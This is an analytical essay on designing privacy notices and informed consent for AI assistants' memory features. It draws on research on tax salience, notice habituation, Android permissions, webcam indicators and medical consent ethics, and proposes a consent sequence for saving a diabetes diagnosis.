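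θ = 1 − 7.6 / (1.59 × 7.375) ≈ 0.35

Beer drinkers paid even less attention to taxes added at the register. Using state records from 1970 to 2003, Chetty and colleagues estimated that drinkers gave these taxes a weight of 0.06 relative to taxes included in the posted price.

Of 91 customers surveyed at the store, three quarters knew the tax rate to within half a percentage point, and the typical customer could correctly say whether the tax applied to seven out of eight products, so ignorance of the tax doesn't explain these results. Sales returned to their earlier level when the tags came down, so the tags had reminded customers of the tax rather than taught them about it. The 0.35 figure is rough because the 750 new tags may have put people off for other reasons. When the team ran the same analysis on randomly chosen products and periods, about 7% of the comparisons showed a fall at least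 as large.

The same weight can be applied to a loss of privacy. Suppose an experienced user gains 4 from mentioning her diabetes, because the recipes get better, and loses 10 from having the assistant keep the diagnosis. If she gives both full weight, she asks for "dinners that suit people with diabetes" without saying she has it. With an attention weight of 0.35, the loss feels like 3.5, less than the 4 she gains, so she mentions the illness. The 4 and the 10 are invented, and there is no reason to expect the shoppers' 0.35 to apply to chats. But the calculation shows how someone who could explain an assistant's memory can still forget about it while planning dinner.

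Unlike the shoppers, the woman in the diabetes example doesn't know that the assistant remembers anything, so her attention weight is zero. She has to learn from a first notice that the assistant has a memory before later notices can remind her of it.

Notices can also make users overreact. The economists' model allows a weight above 1, where people react more strongly to a hidden cost than they would to a visible one. A red warning triangle beside the saved memory "prefers short answers" might have that effect. A price tag states the cost in dollars, which no memory notice can do, because the harm from a saved diagnosis depends on who sees it later. The notice can still tell users what the company saved and where it will use it.

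### Timing, channel, form and control

The designer of a notice has to decide when and where it appears, what form it takes, and whether the user can act on it. *A Design Space for Effective Privacy Notices* (Schaub, Balebako and colleagues, 2015) organised earlier research around these four choices. In slides for a later talk, Schaub (2019) added that a notice should be relevant, understandable and actionable.

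Timing offers the most options. A notice can appear at setup, when the assistant acts, when the user's situation changes, at regular intervals, continuously, or on request. A notice at setup reaches every user once, but the woman would read it weeks before she had anything sensitive to mention. *Your Location has been Shared 5,398 Times!* (Almuhimedi, Schaub and colleagues, 2015) cites an experiment in which a delay of only 15 seconds between a simple privacy notice and the related choice could cancel the notice's effect. A continuous indicator, such as an icon for "memory on", avoids the delay, but it looks the same whether she is discussing pasta or her blood sugar. A notice that appears when the assistant saves something can name what it saved.

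The most obvious place for a notice is the conversation itself. Email and phone notifications reach people who have closed the app, but they are risky for sensitive entries because anyone near a locked phone could read "Saved: you have diabetes" on its screen. Position within the conversation also matters. A line beneath a long list of recipes may be off the bottom of the screen, while a notice above the message box, where Claude puts its notices about sensitive topics, stays in view until the user types again.

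A notice can take the form of text, an icon, sound, vibration or a signal that other software can read. If a user is talking to the assistant while chopping onions, a line of text won't help her. A spoken notice would work better, unless she has guests in the kitchen who would hear it too.

The last choice concerns control. A *blocking* notice waits for an answer, a *non-blocking* one offers a button and lets the user carry on, and a *decoupled* one appears elsewhere, such as on a website. *A Design Space for Privacy Choices* (Feng, Yao and Sadeh, 2021) cites research showing that people feel their privacy is more violated when they learn about a practice and can't do anything about it. A notice without a delete button may therefore upset the user without protecting her any better.

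### Three notices for one diagnosis

After the woman mentions her diabetes, the assistant could show any of these:

- a status line: "Memory updated"
- an itemised notice: "Saved for later conversations: you have diabetes. Delete"
- a question: "These recipes take your diabetes into account. Remember it for later conversations? Remember / Don't remember"

| | Status line | Itemised notice | Question |
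|---|---|---|---|
| When does it appear? | After saving | After saving | Before saving |
| What can a beginner learn from it? | That something has changed | What the assistant saved, and that it will use it again | What the assistant would save, and that she has a choice |
| How does she keep the diagnosis out? | By opening the memory page and deleting it | With one tap | With one tap, or by doing nothing |
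| What happens if she misses it? | The diagnosis stays | The diagnosis stays | The assistant doesn't save it |
| What does it cost someone who wants memory? | Nothing | Nothing | One tap each time |

The row on missed notices matters most because the question, unlike the status line and the itemised notice, protects her even if she doesn't see it. It is also the only one of the three that waits for the express agreement EU law requires for health data. The question opens with the recipes because she is already reading about them.

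For everyday details, an itemised notice is better than asking first. Asking before the assistant saves "cooks for two" would interrupt a user's dinner planning for something that hardly anyone minds, and people answer frequent questions without reading them. The itemised notice is also nearly as short as "Memory updated", so there is little reason to use that status line.

### What people missed on phones and laptops

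Android phones used to show a list of permissions, such as access to contacts or text messages, on the last screen before a user installed an app. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) studied who read it. The researchers surveyed 308 Android users online and met 25 others in a coffee shop. Those 25 each installed a coupon app on their own phone and talked through what they were doing. The researchers didn't mention permissions until the participant had passed the permissions screen, and then asked what had been on it.

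Of the 24 people whose answers counted, four had looked at the permissions. Ten hadn't looked but knew that the screen listed them, and ten didn't know, including two who had taken the list for legal terms. With so few people, the true share who look could be anywhere from 5% to 37%, but 17.5% of the online group also reported looking, so a figure around 17% is plausible. The coffee-shop participants weren't careless in general, since 22 of the 25 brought up user reviews, which helped them choose an app.

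Understanding was even poorer, with only eight of 302 people answering all three questions about permissions correctly. The large headings seem to have misled many of them. One permission, which let an app make phone calls, appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money". Thirty people correctly said it allowed phone calls, but 27 thought it let the app charge their credit card. If users go by the largest words, the largest words in a memory notice should be the saved fact, such as "you have diabetes", rather than the label "Memory". Android has since let users grant permissions individually, so these figures describe an old screen and a badly timed notice.

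The light beside a laptop's camera is more like a memory notice, because it comes on while the user is busy with something else. For *Somebody's Watching Me?* (2015), Portnoff, Lee and colleagues invited 98 people to a laboratory, supposedly to study how they performed computer tasks. The webcam recorded the participants for ten seconds, with its blue light on, while they read, wrote an essay, played a game or watched a talk, and again later while they answered questions on paper.

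When participants were asked afterwards whether anything unexpected had happened, 28% mentioned the light or the camera for the computer task, and nobody did for the paper task. When the researchers offered a list of possible events, 45% chose the light for the computer task and 5% for the paper task. People may pick events they never saw from a list, but the recordings support the higher figures. In 49% of the videos from the computer task, the person looked at the camera, always within the first four seconds.

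Of the 44 people who reported seeing the light during the computer task, 20 did not report that the webcam had recorded them, so seeing the light did not always mean understanding it. In a follow-up experiment, Portnoff and colleagues added full-screen symbols, and the share who noticed rose to 93% during computer tasks and 59% during other tasks. A full-screen symbol makes sense for a camera that may be filming someone undressed, but few people would tolerate one every time an assistant saved a detail about their work.

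### A count that led people to act

Almuhimedi and colleagues studied what people do after a message reaches them. For 22 days, 23 people used their own phones with an app that recorded how often other apps accessed their data. After a week they got a permission manager that let them stop an app from reading their location, contacts, calendar and other data. For the last eight days they also received one message a day, which showed how many apps had accessed a type of data and how many times in total. The message named three of the apps and had a button that opened the permission manager.

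The participants had already had the permission manager for a week, but during those eight days, once they saw the numbers, 95% reviewed their permissions and 58% restricted some of them further. "Your location has been shared 5,398 times" is also harder to ignore than "This app can access your location", because it describes something that has already happened to the reader.

The study had no comparison group that went through the final phase without the messages, and eight days are too few to show whether people would still respond after three months. The messages also highlighted the option to change settings, which may account for some of the changes.

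An assistant could show users a line such as "31 details saved from your chats this month, 4 about your health. Review". The count would surprise a novice, who probably expects it to be zero. But the total doesn't measure harm, because one entry about a diagnosis can matter more than thirty about spreadsheets. The line therefore needs to count sensitive details separately.

Recent work on notices has looked more at design than at how many people see them. *Conflect* (2025) reports that privacy information shown at the point of risk may fail to engage users and may disrupt what they are doing. For mobile apps, it settles on alerts in a sidebar. For assistants, *What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which people judged chatbots with an invisible memory less favourably and those with a visible one more favourably, so a company need not assume that showing its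 assistant's memory will put users off. Neither finding shows how many people notice a line like "Memory updated" in an ordinary conversation. Until someone measures that, the figures for permissions and webcams are the nearest substitute.

### Why announcing every save can hide the important ones

People pay less attention to a notice when they see it repeatedly. This *habituation* is the weakness of telling users about everything, even though that sounds like the most honest policy. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) cites many field and laboratory studies in which users routinely ignored such messages. Felt and colleagues did not set out to measure habituation, but three of their participants volunteered that they had stopped reading permissions, which about 90% of apps displayed. One woman had worried about apps that asked for her location,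 but gradually stopped worrying because so many did.

Ignoring a notice can be reasonable. Chetty and colleagues calculate that a typical shopper who spends $1,000 on a product loses only about $5 by ignoring a 10% sales tax, which may not be worth the effort of working out the tax. Most memory notices matter about as little, but a user who has sensibly learned to skip them will also skip one about her diagnosis.

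An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a user notices the first notice with probability 0.6, and each later one with 0.8 times the previous probability. The assistant saves 20 details, of which the 10th and the 20th are sensitive. The probability of noticing the *n*th notice is then

0.6 × 0.8^(*n* − 1)

If the assistant announces every save, the user notices the two sensitive ones, the 10th and 20th, with probabilities of about 0.08 and 0.01, for an average of 0.09 sensitive notices noticed. If it announces only the sensitive saves, they are the first and second notices she gets, and she notices them with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.48. She then notices 1.08 on average, twelve times as many, although the assistant sends only a tenth of the messages.

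In this model, the probabilities that the user notices each message add up to 3 (0.6 divided by 0.2), even if the series never ends. The company can therefore expect the user to notice at most about three messages, however many it sends. If it announces everything, nearly all of that attention goes to the first few trivial entries.

Announcing only sensitive saves still works better if attention fades more slowly. If the probability of noticing each notice is 0.95 times that of the one before, users notice an average of 0.60 sensitive notices when the assistant announces everything and 1.17 when it announces only the sensitive saves. Attention probably also recovers when notices are rare. The model leaves this out, and including it would favour the selective policy further. A company might be able to keep an unobtrusive line for everyday saves if it gave sensitive ones a distinctive design,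 but only if ignoring the everyday notices doesn't lead people to ignore the distinctive ones.

The selective policy has a drawback for novices, though. When the assistant announces every save, a novice has a 96% chance of noticing at least one of the nine notices that come before the first sensitive save, and so of learning by then that the assistant remembers things. When it announces only sensitive saves, it saves nine details before telling her anything. A company could announce the first save, whatever it is about, and after that only the sensitive ones. A novice would then have a 60% chance of learning about memory from something harmless, but she would notice an average of 0.86 sensitive notices instead of 1.08. That tradeoff seems worthwhile for a product with many beginners.

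### Who decides what is sensitive

Under a selective policy, the company's software determines which saves a user hears about. If it doesn't classify "no longer cooks with sugar" as a remark about health, the woman gets no notice and can't know that she should have had one.

On average, such mistakes don't overturn the result. If the software recognises each sensitive save nine times out of ten, the expected number of sensitive notices that users notice drops from 1.08 to 0.98. Announcing everything would be the better policy only if the software missed more than nine in ten sensitive saves. Three false alarms before the first sensitive notice reduce the figure to 0.55, because unnecessary notices also use up attention.

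However, the average doesn't show who is affected by the mistakes. The software is likely to fail repeatedly for people who describe their illness indirectly, or who are sensitive about things that no official list contains. Xu and colleagues asked 146 people about times they had wanted an assistant to forget something they had told it, and sorted the 179 incidents into 15 categories. These include stigmatised or taboo activities, as well as disclosures that the usual lists of sensitive data leave out, such as emotionally vulnerable experiences. The researchers recruited only people who had wanted an assistant to forget something, so the survey can't show how common these concerns are. But a company that copies its list from the GDPR will miss some of them.

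Their program, FENCE, lets users select categories in advance and keeps any conversation that touches on them out of memory unless the user makes an exception. In a test with 15 people, participants described this as more usable and trustworthy than deleting entries afterwards. All of them had previously wanted an assistant not to retain something, so they already understood the problem. A user who doesn't know that the assistant has a memory can't choose categories for it. Because FENCE excludes the whole conversation, it would also discard unrelated facts, such as that the user cooks for two. And it still relies on software to detect the selected categories.

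With a periodic digest, the assistant doesn't have to detect which saves are sensitive. After every ten saves, for example, it could list all ten, each with a delete button. In the worked example, the user would get two digests, each with one sensitive entry, and would notice the first with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.48. If she read every line of the digests she noticed, she would see 1.08 sensitive entries on average, the same as with perfect selective notices. People skim lists, though. If she took in any given line only half the time, she would see 0.54 on average, still six times as many as if the assistant announced every save separately.

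| Policy | Sensitive entries noticed, out of 2 | Chance of noticing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Announce every save | 0.09 | 9% |
| Announce only sensitive saves | 1.08 | 79% |
| Announce the first save, then only sensitive ones | 0.86 | 68% |
| Digest after every ten saves, read in full | 1.08 | 79% |
| Digest after every ten saves, half the lines read | 0.54 | 47% |

The example makes the digest look more effective than it is, because each sensitive entry happens to come just before a digest. If the diagnosis had been the first of the ten saves, the assistant could have used it in several conversations before she saw the list. A digest is therefore a poor substitute for an immediate notice about something the software recognises, though it is a good way to catch what the software missed.

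A company can use both immediate notices and digests. If habituation carries over between them, adding the two digests means the user would notice about 9% fewer immediate notices. The digest can list the entries that the software considers most sensitive first, so that a mistake would only move an entry down the list instead of hiding it. People will probably read no more than about ten lines, so a heavy user's digest would need to group entries by subject, with the full wording one tap away.

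### Saving only what the assistant can announce

Once a user has turned on memory for sensitive topics, Claude tells them each time it saves something about one. On phone apps too old to show this notice, Anthropic has Claude leave sensitive topics out of memory. The more common approach would be to save the detail anyway and explain in a help page that some users won't see the notice.

Under the rule, Claude acts only if the notice appears, so a technical fault may inconvenience the user but won't reduce her privacy. If she tells an outdated app about her diabetes, she will have to mention it again next time. She may also wonder why Claude forgot something she had allowed it to remember, so a line in the app about updating would help.

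Displaying a notice doesn't guarantee that anyone reads it. With the invented figures above, 40% of users would miss even the first notice. The rule works for Claude partly because these users have already agreed to let it save sensitive topics, so the notice only has to remind them. For a novice who hasn't agreed to anything, the assistant should wait for an answer, not just for the notice to appear.

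The same principle would also work when the user can't see a message for other reasons. Anthropic's Cowork, which carries out longer tasks, shares its memory with ordinary chats when it runs in the cloud. A user may hand over a task and do something else, and she would miss a notice that appears and disappears while she is away. The software could hold back any sensitive memory entry until she returns. A voice assistant could do the same until she next looks at a screen.

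### Notices for background synthesis

Background synthesis has no moment of saving to attach a notice to, and if the assistant announced every rewrite, users would get used to the notices and become less likely to notice them. Claude's older memory, which a small number of organisations still use, would produce one notice a day. Under the assumptions of the worked example, a user would have only a 3% chance of noticing the fourteenth.

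A better approach is to notify users about new claims in their profile, not new wording. Changing "You're going to Singapore" to "You went to Singapore" wouldn't surprise a user, but she would be surprised if a process that had read her chats about dinner, blood sugar and shoes added "is worried about complications of diabetes". Software can find new claims by comparing the old and new profiles for statements with no earlier counterpart, although it will sometimes misjudge what counts as new.

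The company can also create a moment to notify the user, which synthesis lacks. The next time the woman opens the assistant, it could show "New in your profile, based on three chats: you are worried about complications of diabetes. Keep / Correct / Remove". The software would not use the sentence in any reply until she answered. This adapts Claude's rule, applying it to use instead of saving. The sentence would still be stored while it awaited approval, though, and in the EU the company would need her explicit consent before even drawing such a conclusion about her health.

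The notice should show the conclusion itself. Feng and colleagues cite research in which people reconsidered their phone's privacy settings after seeing what apps could infer from their location. A notice that says only "Your profile has changed" would give the woman no reason to look, but a sentence about her worries would, especially if it is wrong. She should be able to open the three chats with one tap to see where the sentence came from.

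These notices can only be as complete as the records they are compiled from. In the audit by Jarin and colleagues, the memory pages left out some details that the assistants had stored. A digest compiled from such a page would leave out the same details and give false confidence even to a user who read every line. The company should compile the digest from the stored profile itself, and include any details that its software can retrieve from past chats without writing them into the profile.

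## Obtaining consent from users who are new to assistants

A user who notices a message about an assistant's memory hasn't agreed to anything. Doctors have a similar problem because they need permission from patients, who know much less about a treatment than the doctors do. Medical ethics has a detailed account of what such permission requires.

### The conditions of informed consent

In *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, the bioethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp (1986) list five elements of informed consent on which most writers agree: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and consent. A patient gives informed consent to an operation if she is thoroughly informed about it, understands what she is told, acts voluntarily, is competent to decide, and consents.

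Faden and Beauchamp think this list describes hospital rules better than it describes consent. A doctor who needs an operation may understand it perfectly without anyone disclosing anything. A patient can also go along with a doctor's plan without giving permission for it, as a child submits to a punishment at school. In their view, the patient has to *authorise* the doctor. She intentionally gives the doctor a right to act, with substantial understanding and without others controlling her, and knowingly takes on some of the responsibility for the result.

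Consent also affects who is responsible for what an assistant does. If a woman's partner reads "has diabetes" on her screen, the company can argue that she accepted the risk if she gave permission, but not if she never knew there was anything to permit.

Suppose that on a user's first day, the assistant showed her "Help that's built around you. By continuing, you accept our terms and privacy policy" above a single button, "Continue", and she tapped it to get to her dinner ideas.

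| Condition | Does the tap meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Barely | The policy may describe memory, but the screen doesn't mention it |
| Understanding | No | She doesn't know that an assistant can remember |
| Voluntariness | Doubtful | Nobody pressures her, but her only alternative is to go without the assistant |
| Competence | Yes | She is an adult who can follow a plain explanation |
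| Authorisation | No | She meant to open the app, not to permit a practice she had never heard of |

Adding a sentence about memory would fix the disclosure, and a second button, "Continue without memory", would give the user a real choice. Neither would guarantee that she understood. Still, the company can't treat her inexperience as incompetence and decide for her, because an explanation could teach her what she doesn't know.

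An experienced user might tap the same button knowing what memory does, and so authorise it. The company's records would show the same tap for both women. Faden and Beauchamp use the term *effective consent* for permission that satisfies an institution's rules, whether or not the person has authorised anything. Hospital staff sometimes talk about "consenting the patient", meaning getting a signature. In an American survey that Faden and Beauchamp cite, 21% of the public did not know what "informed consent" meant, and one of the most common answers was that the patient lets the doctor do whatever he thinks best.

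The encyclopedia article *Informed Consent* gives a later list of the elements of consent, which adds a recommendation. A patient can give weight to a doctor's recommendation because the doctor has a duty to her. A company that benefits when users turn on an assistant's memory is in a different position, so it should not label the button that turns it on "Recommended".

### What users believe about memory

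In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), Zhang, Ma and colleagues interviewed 18 people in China about ChatGPT's memory. ("RAG" means looking up stored text and giving it to the model, as in the birthday cake example.) The participants were aged 19 to 27, and most had a background in engineering, science or design.

Participants' beliefs about assistants' memory differed widely. Some thought an assistant remembered things only within one conversation, so they opened a new chat when it got stuck on a bad instruction. Others thought the company trained its model on their chats, so that what they typed might reach other users. A third group, often with some technical knowledge, came closest to the truth and described software that picks out or summarises what to keep. One participant wasn't sure that a memory function existed at all.

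Some of these people had used older versions of ChatGPT and other assistants, so their belief that memory ends with the conversation may once have been true of a product they used. But a user who still believes this would misunderstand a question about memory. The woman with diabetes, for example, might agree to "use details from your chats" because she thinks it means only the current chat.

Using an assistant for a long time doesn't necessarily correct such beliefs. In *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States, most of whom had used assistants for over a year. One participant with a spinal cord injury, whose memory setting was on, said, "I don't really notice when AI does save stuff to memory". Another, aged between 65 and 74, learned during the interview that assistants keep any memories at all. This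 participant already kept questions general to protect their privacy, and described being able to see and delete memories as "a safety net, a safeguard".

Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 ChatGPT users for *AI Never Forgets*, and most were unpleasantly surprised to learn what ChatGPT remembered about them. The samples in these three studies are too small to show how common a belief is. The studies also recruited people who had already used assistants, so true beginners probably know less.

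### Not knowing and not minding

Users who don't change a privacy setting may not know what happens to their chats, or they may know and not mind. Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025), in *Hoovered up as a data point*, surveyed 211 people in the UK who used an assistant at least once a month. They described ten things that might happen to a user's chats, and asked about knowledge and concern separately. The table gives four of the ten.

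| What might happen | Had heard of it before | Quite or very concerned |
|---|---|---|
| The company trains its models on the chats | 76% | 9% |
| The company's staff read the chats | 40% | 25% |
| The company sells insights about a user's health to advertisers | 39% | 52% |
| The company sells predictions about a user's finances to credit agencies | 20% | 59% |

Of the sample, 76% had heard of training and 74% were at most slightly concerned about it, so at least half knew about it and didn't much mind. Only 20% had heard of financial predictions, but 59% were quite or very concerned about them, so at least 39% were concerned about a practice they had never heard of.

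Some of that concern may come from the survey itself, because a vivid description of a harm can worry people who would otherwise never think about it. The survey also didn't ask about memory, but it shows that a company can't take a user's silence for approval. Tran, Lu and colleagues, in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, likewise found that the behavior of 300 American ChatGPT users didn't match their concerns.

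A user may also know what an assistant does on its own and dislike it, but do nothing because she thinks objecting is pointless. Fourteen of Malki's participants expressed distrust or resignation, and one felt that avoiding assistants wouldn't protect them. Another described the problem with consent: "you're not sure what you're even being asked permission for".

Even people who use a control may misunderstand it. When Malki and colleagues showed participants a setting that stops a company from training on their chats, 36% thought it would also remove what the model had already learned from them. A user who taps "Don't remember" might similarly think she has erased the conversation.

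Each of these problems needs a different remedy. Users who don't know about memory need an explanation, those who have given up need evidence that the controls work, and those who know and don't mind mostly need the company to stop asking.

### The argument that consent can't work

Several critics think that better explanations won't save consent. Applied to an assistant's memory, their argument runs as follows:

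1. A person consents to something only if she understands what she is permitting.
2. People don't read notices.
3. A notice short enough to read leaves out what matters.
4. When a user signs up, nobody can know what the company will later infer about her.
5. So a user who agrees at sign-up hasn't consented to much of what follows.

There is strong evidence that people don't read privacy policies. In the survey by Malki and colleagues, 24% of participants said they had read an assistant's policy. The true figure is probably lower, since Malki and colleagues cite an earlier British study in which fewer than 1% of people clicked on a privacy policy. There is weaker evidence that people don't read messages about something that has just happened to them. When Almuhimedi and colleagues showed people how often apps had accessed their data, nearly all of them reviewed their permissions.

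Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014) describe a *transparency paradox* in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*. The details that would convey the real effect of a data practice would confuse even sophisticated users, but a notice without them is misleading. For example, "We remember your diabetes so that recipes suit you" is clear and true, but it leaves out that the diagnosis might shape a web search or remain after the user deletes the chat. A notice that covered every such possibility would fill a page, and the user wouldn't read it.

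The paradox is weaker for a single memory than for a whole privacy policy. If the memory is a diagnosis, a designer can pick the two or three consequences that matter most and fit them under a list of recipes. But the company still decides what to leave out, and it has an interest in leaving out the unattractive parts.

The claim about inference is harder to answer. Barocas and Nissenbaum argue that advance notice is impossible when the value of data lies in uses nobody has anticipated. On the woman's first day, neither she nor the company could have known that chats about dinner, blood sugar and shoes would produce the entry "is worried about complications of diabetes".

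Refusing also has limits. Barocas and Nissenbaum describe how the American retailer Target studied the purchases of the small group of customers who had joined its baby shower registry to learn what pregnant women tend to buy. It could then identify other customers who were likely to be pregnant but hadn't told it. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the "tyranny of the minority". If some users let an assistant remember their diabetes, the company could learn how people with diabetes talk about food and recognise the illness in users who had refused. A language model can probably infer some illnesses already, because its training text includes so much writing by people who have them. If the woman refuses, the company doesn't store her diagnosis, but the assistant may still infer it from her questions about food.

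Barocas and Nissenbaum would keep consent but object to making it the only safeguard. In medicine, a review board examines unusual or risky studies before any patient sees a consent form, and rejects those whose risks aren't worth taking. For assistants, this would mean that a company could not ask a user for permission to sell her diagnosis to an insurer, however clearly it worded the question.

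### Giving consent less legal force

The law professor Daniel Solove goes further in *Murky Consent* (2024), arguing that consent in privacy law is mostly a fiction. American law often treats people as agreeing because they keep using a service. European law requires express agreement, but people still can't judge the consequences, and far too many organisations ask for it. Solove would keep consent but give it less legal force. It would permit only limited use of the data, and regulators could set it aside. The company would also have duties to ask properly, respect people's reasonable expectations, be loyal to them, and avoid exposing them to unreasonable risk.

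Under such a rule, a tap on "Remember" would let the company use the fact that the woman has diabetes to plan her meals, but not to show her advertisements for glucose meters. The proposal's main attraction is that it would protect her even if she had tapped without reading.

If regulators can override a user's consent, her permission counts for less even when she means it. A woman who understands how an assistant's memory works may want it to remember everything about her illness, but a regulator might decide that this is too risky. It is also unclear what loyalty requires of an assistant. It could mean storing a user's severe allergy without asking, or it could mean not doing so because that would be intrusive.

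Both concerns can be at least partly met if consent permits more when there is better evidence that the user understood. A beginner's hurried tap would permit one narrow use for a short time, while a decision she makes after seeing the assistant use its memory would permit more. A company could adopt this rule without waiting for legislators.

### Better ways to ask

The critics' argument is convincing about consent at sign-up, but much less so about a specific question the assistant asks later, when it has something to show the user.

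Companies could improve consent by waiting before they ask a new user about memory. Faden and Beauchamp mention medical rules that require a day between asking for consent and starting the procedure. A few conversations would serve a similar purpose for a novice, because she would learn what she uses the assistant for and might get tired of repeating herself. The company shouldn't wait too long, though. Tech Policy Press' *Forget Me, Forget Me Not* says an agent might become indispensable after years of reading someone's correspondence, and by then she would lose much more by refusing. Until she has answered, the assistant has to leave sensitive topics out of memory.

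The question should contain a real example from the user's own chat. An entry such as "has diabetes" shows her what would be saved more clearly than the phrase "details about you", which she could take to mean something harmless. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the content of the memories is what surprises people. The software can draft the entry from the open conversation without saving it, show it to her, and discard it if she declines.

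A new user also needs examples of what the memory will do, including an unwelcome one. One person Taheri and colleagues interviewed had told an assistant that caregivers helped in the morning. Whenever the assistant then suggested a glass of water, it also said to have the caregivers loosen the bottle cap, even when no caregiver was there. A company would prefer to advertise memory with a well-chosen recipe, but a beginner would learn more from a poorly chosen one, such as the sugarless cake for a nephew.

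Consent can also be narrow. Faden and Beauchamp point out that a person can authorise someone to act within general guidelines or to do one carefully defined thing. "Remember my diabetes when I ask about food" is a narrow authorisation, and it partly solves the problem of unforeseen inferences. If the assistant later concludes that the user is worried about complications, the permission doesn't cover that conclusion, so the company has to ask again or not use it.

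Participants in the FENCE test by Xu and colleagues liked setting rules in advance, but rules are hard to set when they have to cover every situation. One of Taheri's participants knew that a business assistant would never need to know about their diet, but couldn't say in advance when other facts would be relevant. A company should therefore ask for consent to one purpose at first, and ask about another only when it comes up.

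A short comprehension check can show whether the explanation worked. Medical consent rules sometimes require evidence that the patient has understood. Suppose 40% of the users who tap "Remember" understand what it does and always answer correctly, and the rest guess. If the check has one question with two possible answers, half of the guessers pass, and the share of those passing who really understand is

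0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5) ≈ 57%

With three possible answers the share rises to 67%, and with two such questions to 86%. The 40% is invented, but the calculation shows that a single yes-or-no question is weak evidence. More questions would give better evidence but also annoy people and lead some of them to guess. One question with three answers seems a reasonable compromise, particularly if one of the wrong answers is the common belief that memory ends with the chat. If the user answers wrong, the assistant should assume the explanation was unclear, explain again in other words, and save nothing for now.

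Finally, a mistaken "yes" is less serious if the user can easily reverse it. This works well for an entry like "cooks for two". For a diagnosis, it works only if deletion really removes the entry, and the audit by Jarin and colleagues gives reason to doubt that. Deletion also can't make her partner forget what he has read. The option to reverse is therefore a poor reason to save sensitive information before asking.

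### When a default respects users better than a question

Asking users more questions is not always better for them. Taheri and colleagues suggested a control on each message that would let people decide whether the assistant should remember it. Of the eight participants who discussed the idea, four turned it down. One expected to be frustrated by it, and another was happy with memory as it was. A participant who didn't notice when the assistant saved memories would never have used it.

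A company that counted all four as people who trust it to decide would have been wrong about the fourth, who didn't want the assistant to remember them at all. Another participant thought that controls over what conversations share would "probably be overwhelming" and added that "the less I know, the better", but still wanted a way to make the assistant forget personal health symptoms. All five people who discussed a visible record of what the assistant stores and where it gets the information in its answers liked the idea. These people seem to want to make few decisions but see clearly what the assistant does, though the evidence is only suggestive because there were just 12 participants and most of the ideas came from the interviewer.

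Weakening memory also hurts some users more than others. Seven of the 12 were glad when an assistant remembered information about their disability or body in later conversations. Two of them type slowly, so repeating an explanation in every chat is hard work, and a series of consent questions adds to it.

In medical ethics, Faden and Beauchamp accept that doctors will make many routine, low-risk decisions alone, and that a patient who would rather not decide can authorise a doctor to make all the decisions about her treatment. But that patient knows there are decisions to make, while a novice who has never heard of an assistant's memory hasn't authorised the assistant to make decisions about it.

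According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, the practice replaced a medical ethos that relied on trust in physicians' decisions, often on the assumption that the "doctor knows best". An AI company has a weaker claim to such trust than a doctor, because it profits from the feature and no professional body can bar it from practising. Users seem to take a similar view. According to Taheri, the ChatGPT users in the study by Tran and colleagues gave more weight to safeguards such as anonymisation than to whether the recipient of their data was trustworthy.

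Using a default can respect a user more than asking for her consent when she would probably agree if she understood, when a mistake would do little harm and be easy to undo, and when outsiders can check that the company keeps to its limits. Remembering that she cooks for two, for example, meets the first two conditions, and an outside audit could meet the third, so asking her about it would mostly waste her time.

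An assistant shouldn't save a new user's diabetes diagnosis by default, because doing so could harm her. If the default is not to save it, she can rely on that without understanding how the assistant's memory works. The company can still ask whether she wants the diagnosis saved and treat silence as "no", which lets her make a choice or ignore the question and carry on with what she was doing. This default is somewhat less convenient, since she may have to mention her diabetes again next week.

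### Teenagers

Faden and Beauchamp describe a 19-year-old, Carol, who gives a kidney to her injured twin. She understands the operation and wants it, but her state's legal age for consenting to surgery is 21, so her consent isn't effective. A teenager may understand an assistant's memory better than her parents do and still be too young to give valid permission. If a company relies on consent under the GDPR, a parent has to give or authorise it for a child under 16, though countries can set that age as low as 13.

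A parent's approval doesn't help a teenager understand what the assistant does, so she needs the same explanation as an adult. Parental controls can still help. Since September 2025, for example, OpenAI has let parents turn off memory on a teenager's linked account. Letting parents read the memories would be a mistake, because a teenager may have told the assistant about a pregnancy or her sexual orientation when she couldn't tell her parents. The safest policy is to keep sensitive topics out of teenagers' memory and not to ask for permission to store them.

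### A consent sequence for the diagnosis

This sequence is for an adult whose assistant starts with memory on for everyday details and off for sensitive ones. A company would need to test the wording on beginners.

1. The first screen informs her and doesn't ask for consent: "This assistant remembers everyday details from your chats, such as how many people you cook for, and uses them later. It doesn't keep anything about your health unless you agree." The buttons are "Start" and "Start without memory".

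2. She asks for dinner ideas and mentions her diabetes. The assistant takes it into account in the recipes, saves nothing, and shows a question above the message box: "These recipes take your diabetes into account. Remember it for later conversations?" Below it are the details: "We would save 'has diabetes' in your account and use it when you ask about food, including food for other people. Anyone who can open your account could see it." The "we" is followed by the company's name, because people easily forget that they are telling a company as well as an assistant. The buttons, "Remember" and "Don't remember", are the same size.

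3. If she declines or ignores the question, the assistant doesn't save the diagnosis and doesn't ask about it again. The software has to record that it has already asked, but it should leave out the topic. A record such as "declined to save diabetes" would reveal the illness she wanted to keep private.

4. If she taps "Remember", the assistant checks the explanation with one question: "Next month you ask for a birthday cake for your nephew. What could happen?" The possible answers are "It could suggest less sugar because of my diabetes", "Nothing, because it forgets when I close this chat" and "It would check with my doctor first". After a wrong answer, she reads: "It would still remember your diabetes next month, so it could suggest less sugar. We haven't saved anything. To save it later, type 'remember my diabetes'."

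5. After the right answer, the assistant saves the entry and confirms it: "Saved: has diabetes. Used only when you ask about food. Undo". This first permission is provisional. If the entry hasn't affected an answer within 60 days, the software deletes it.

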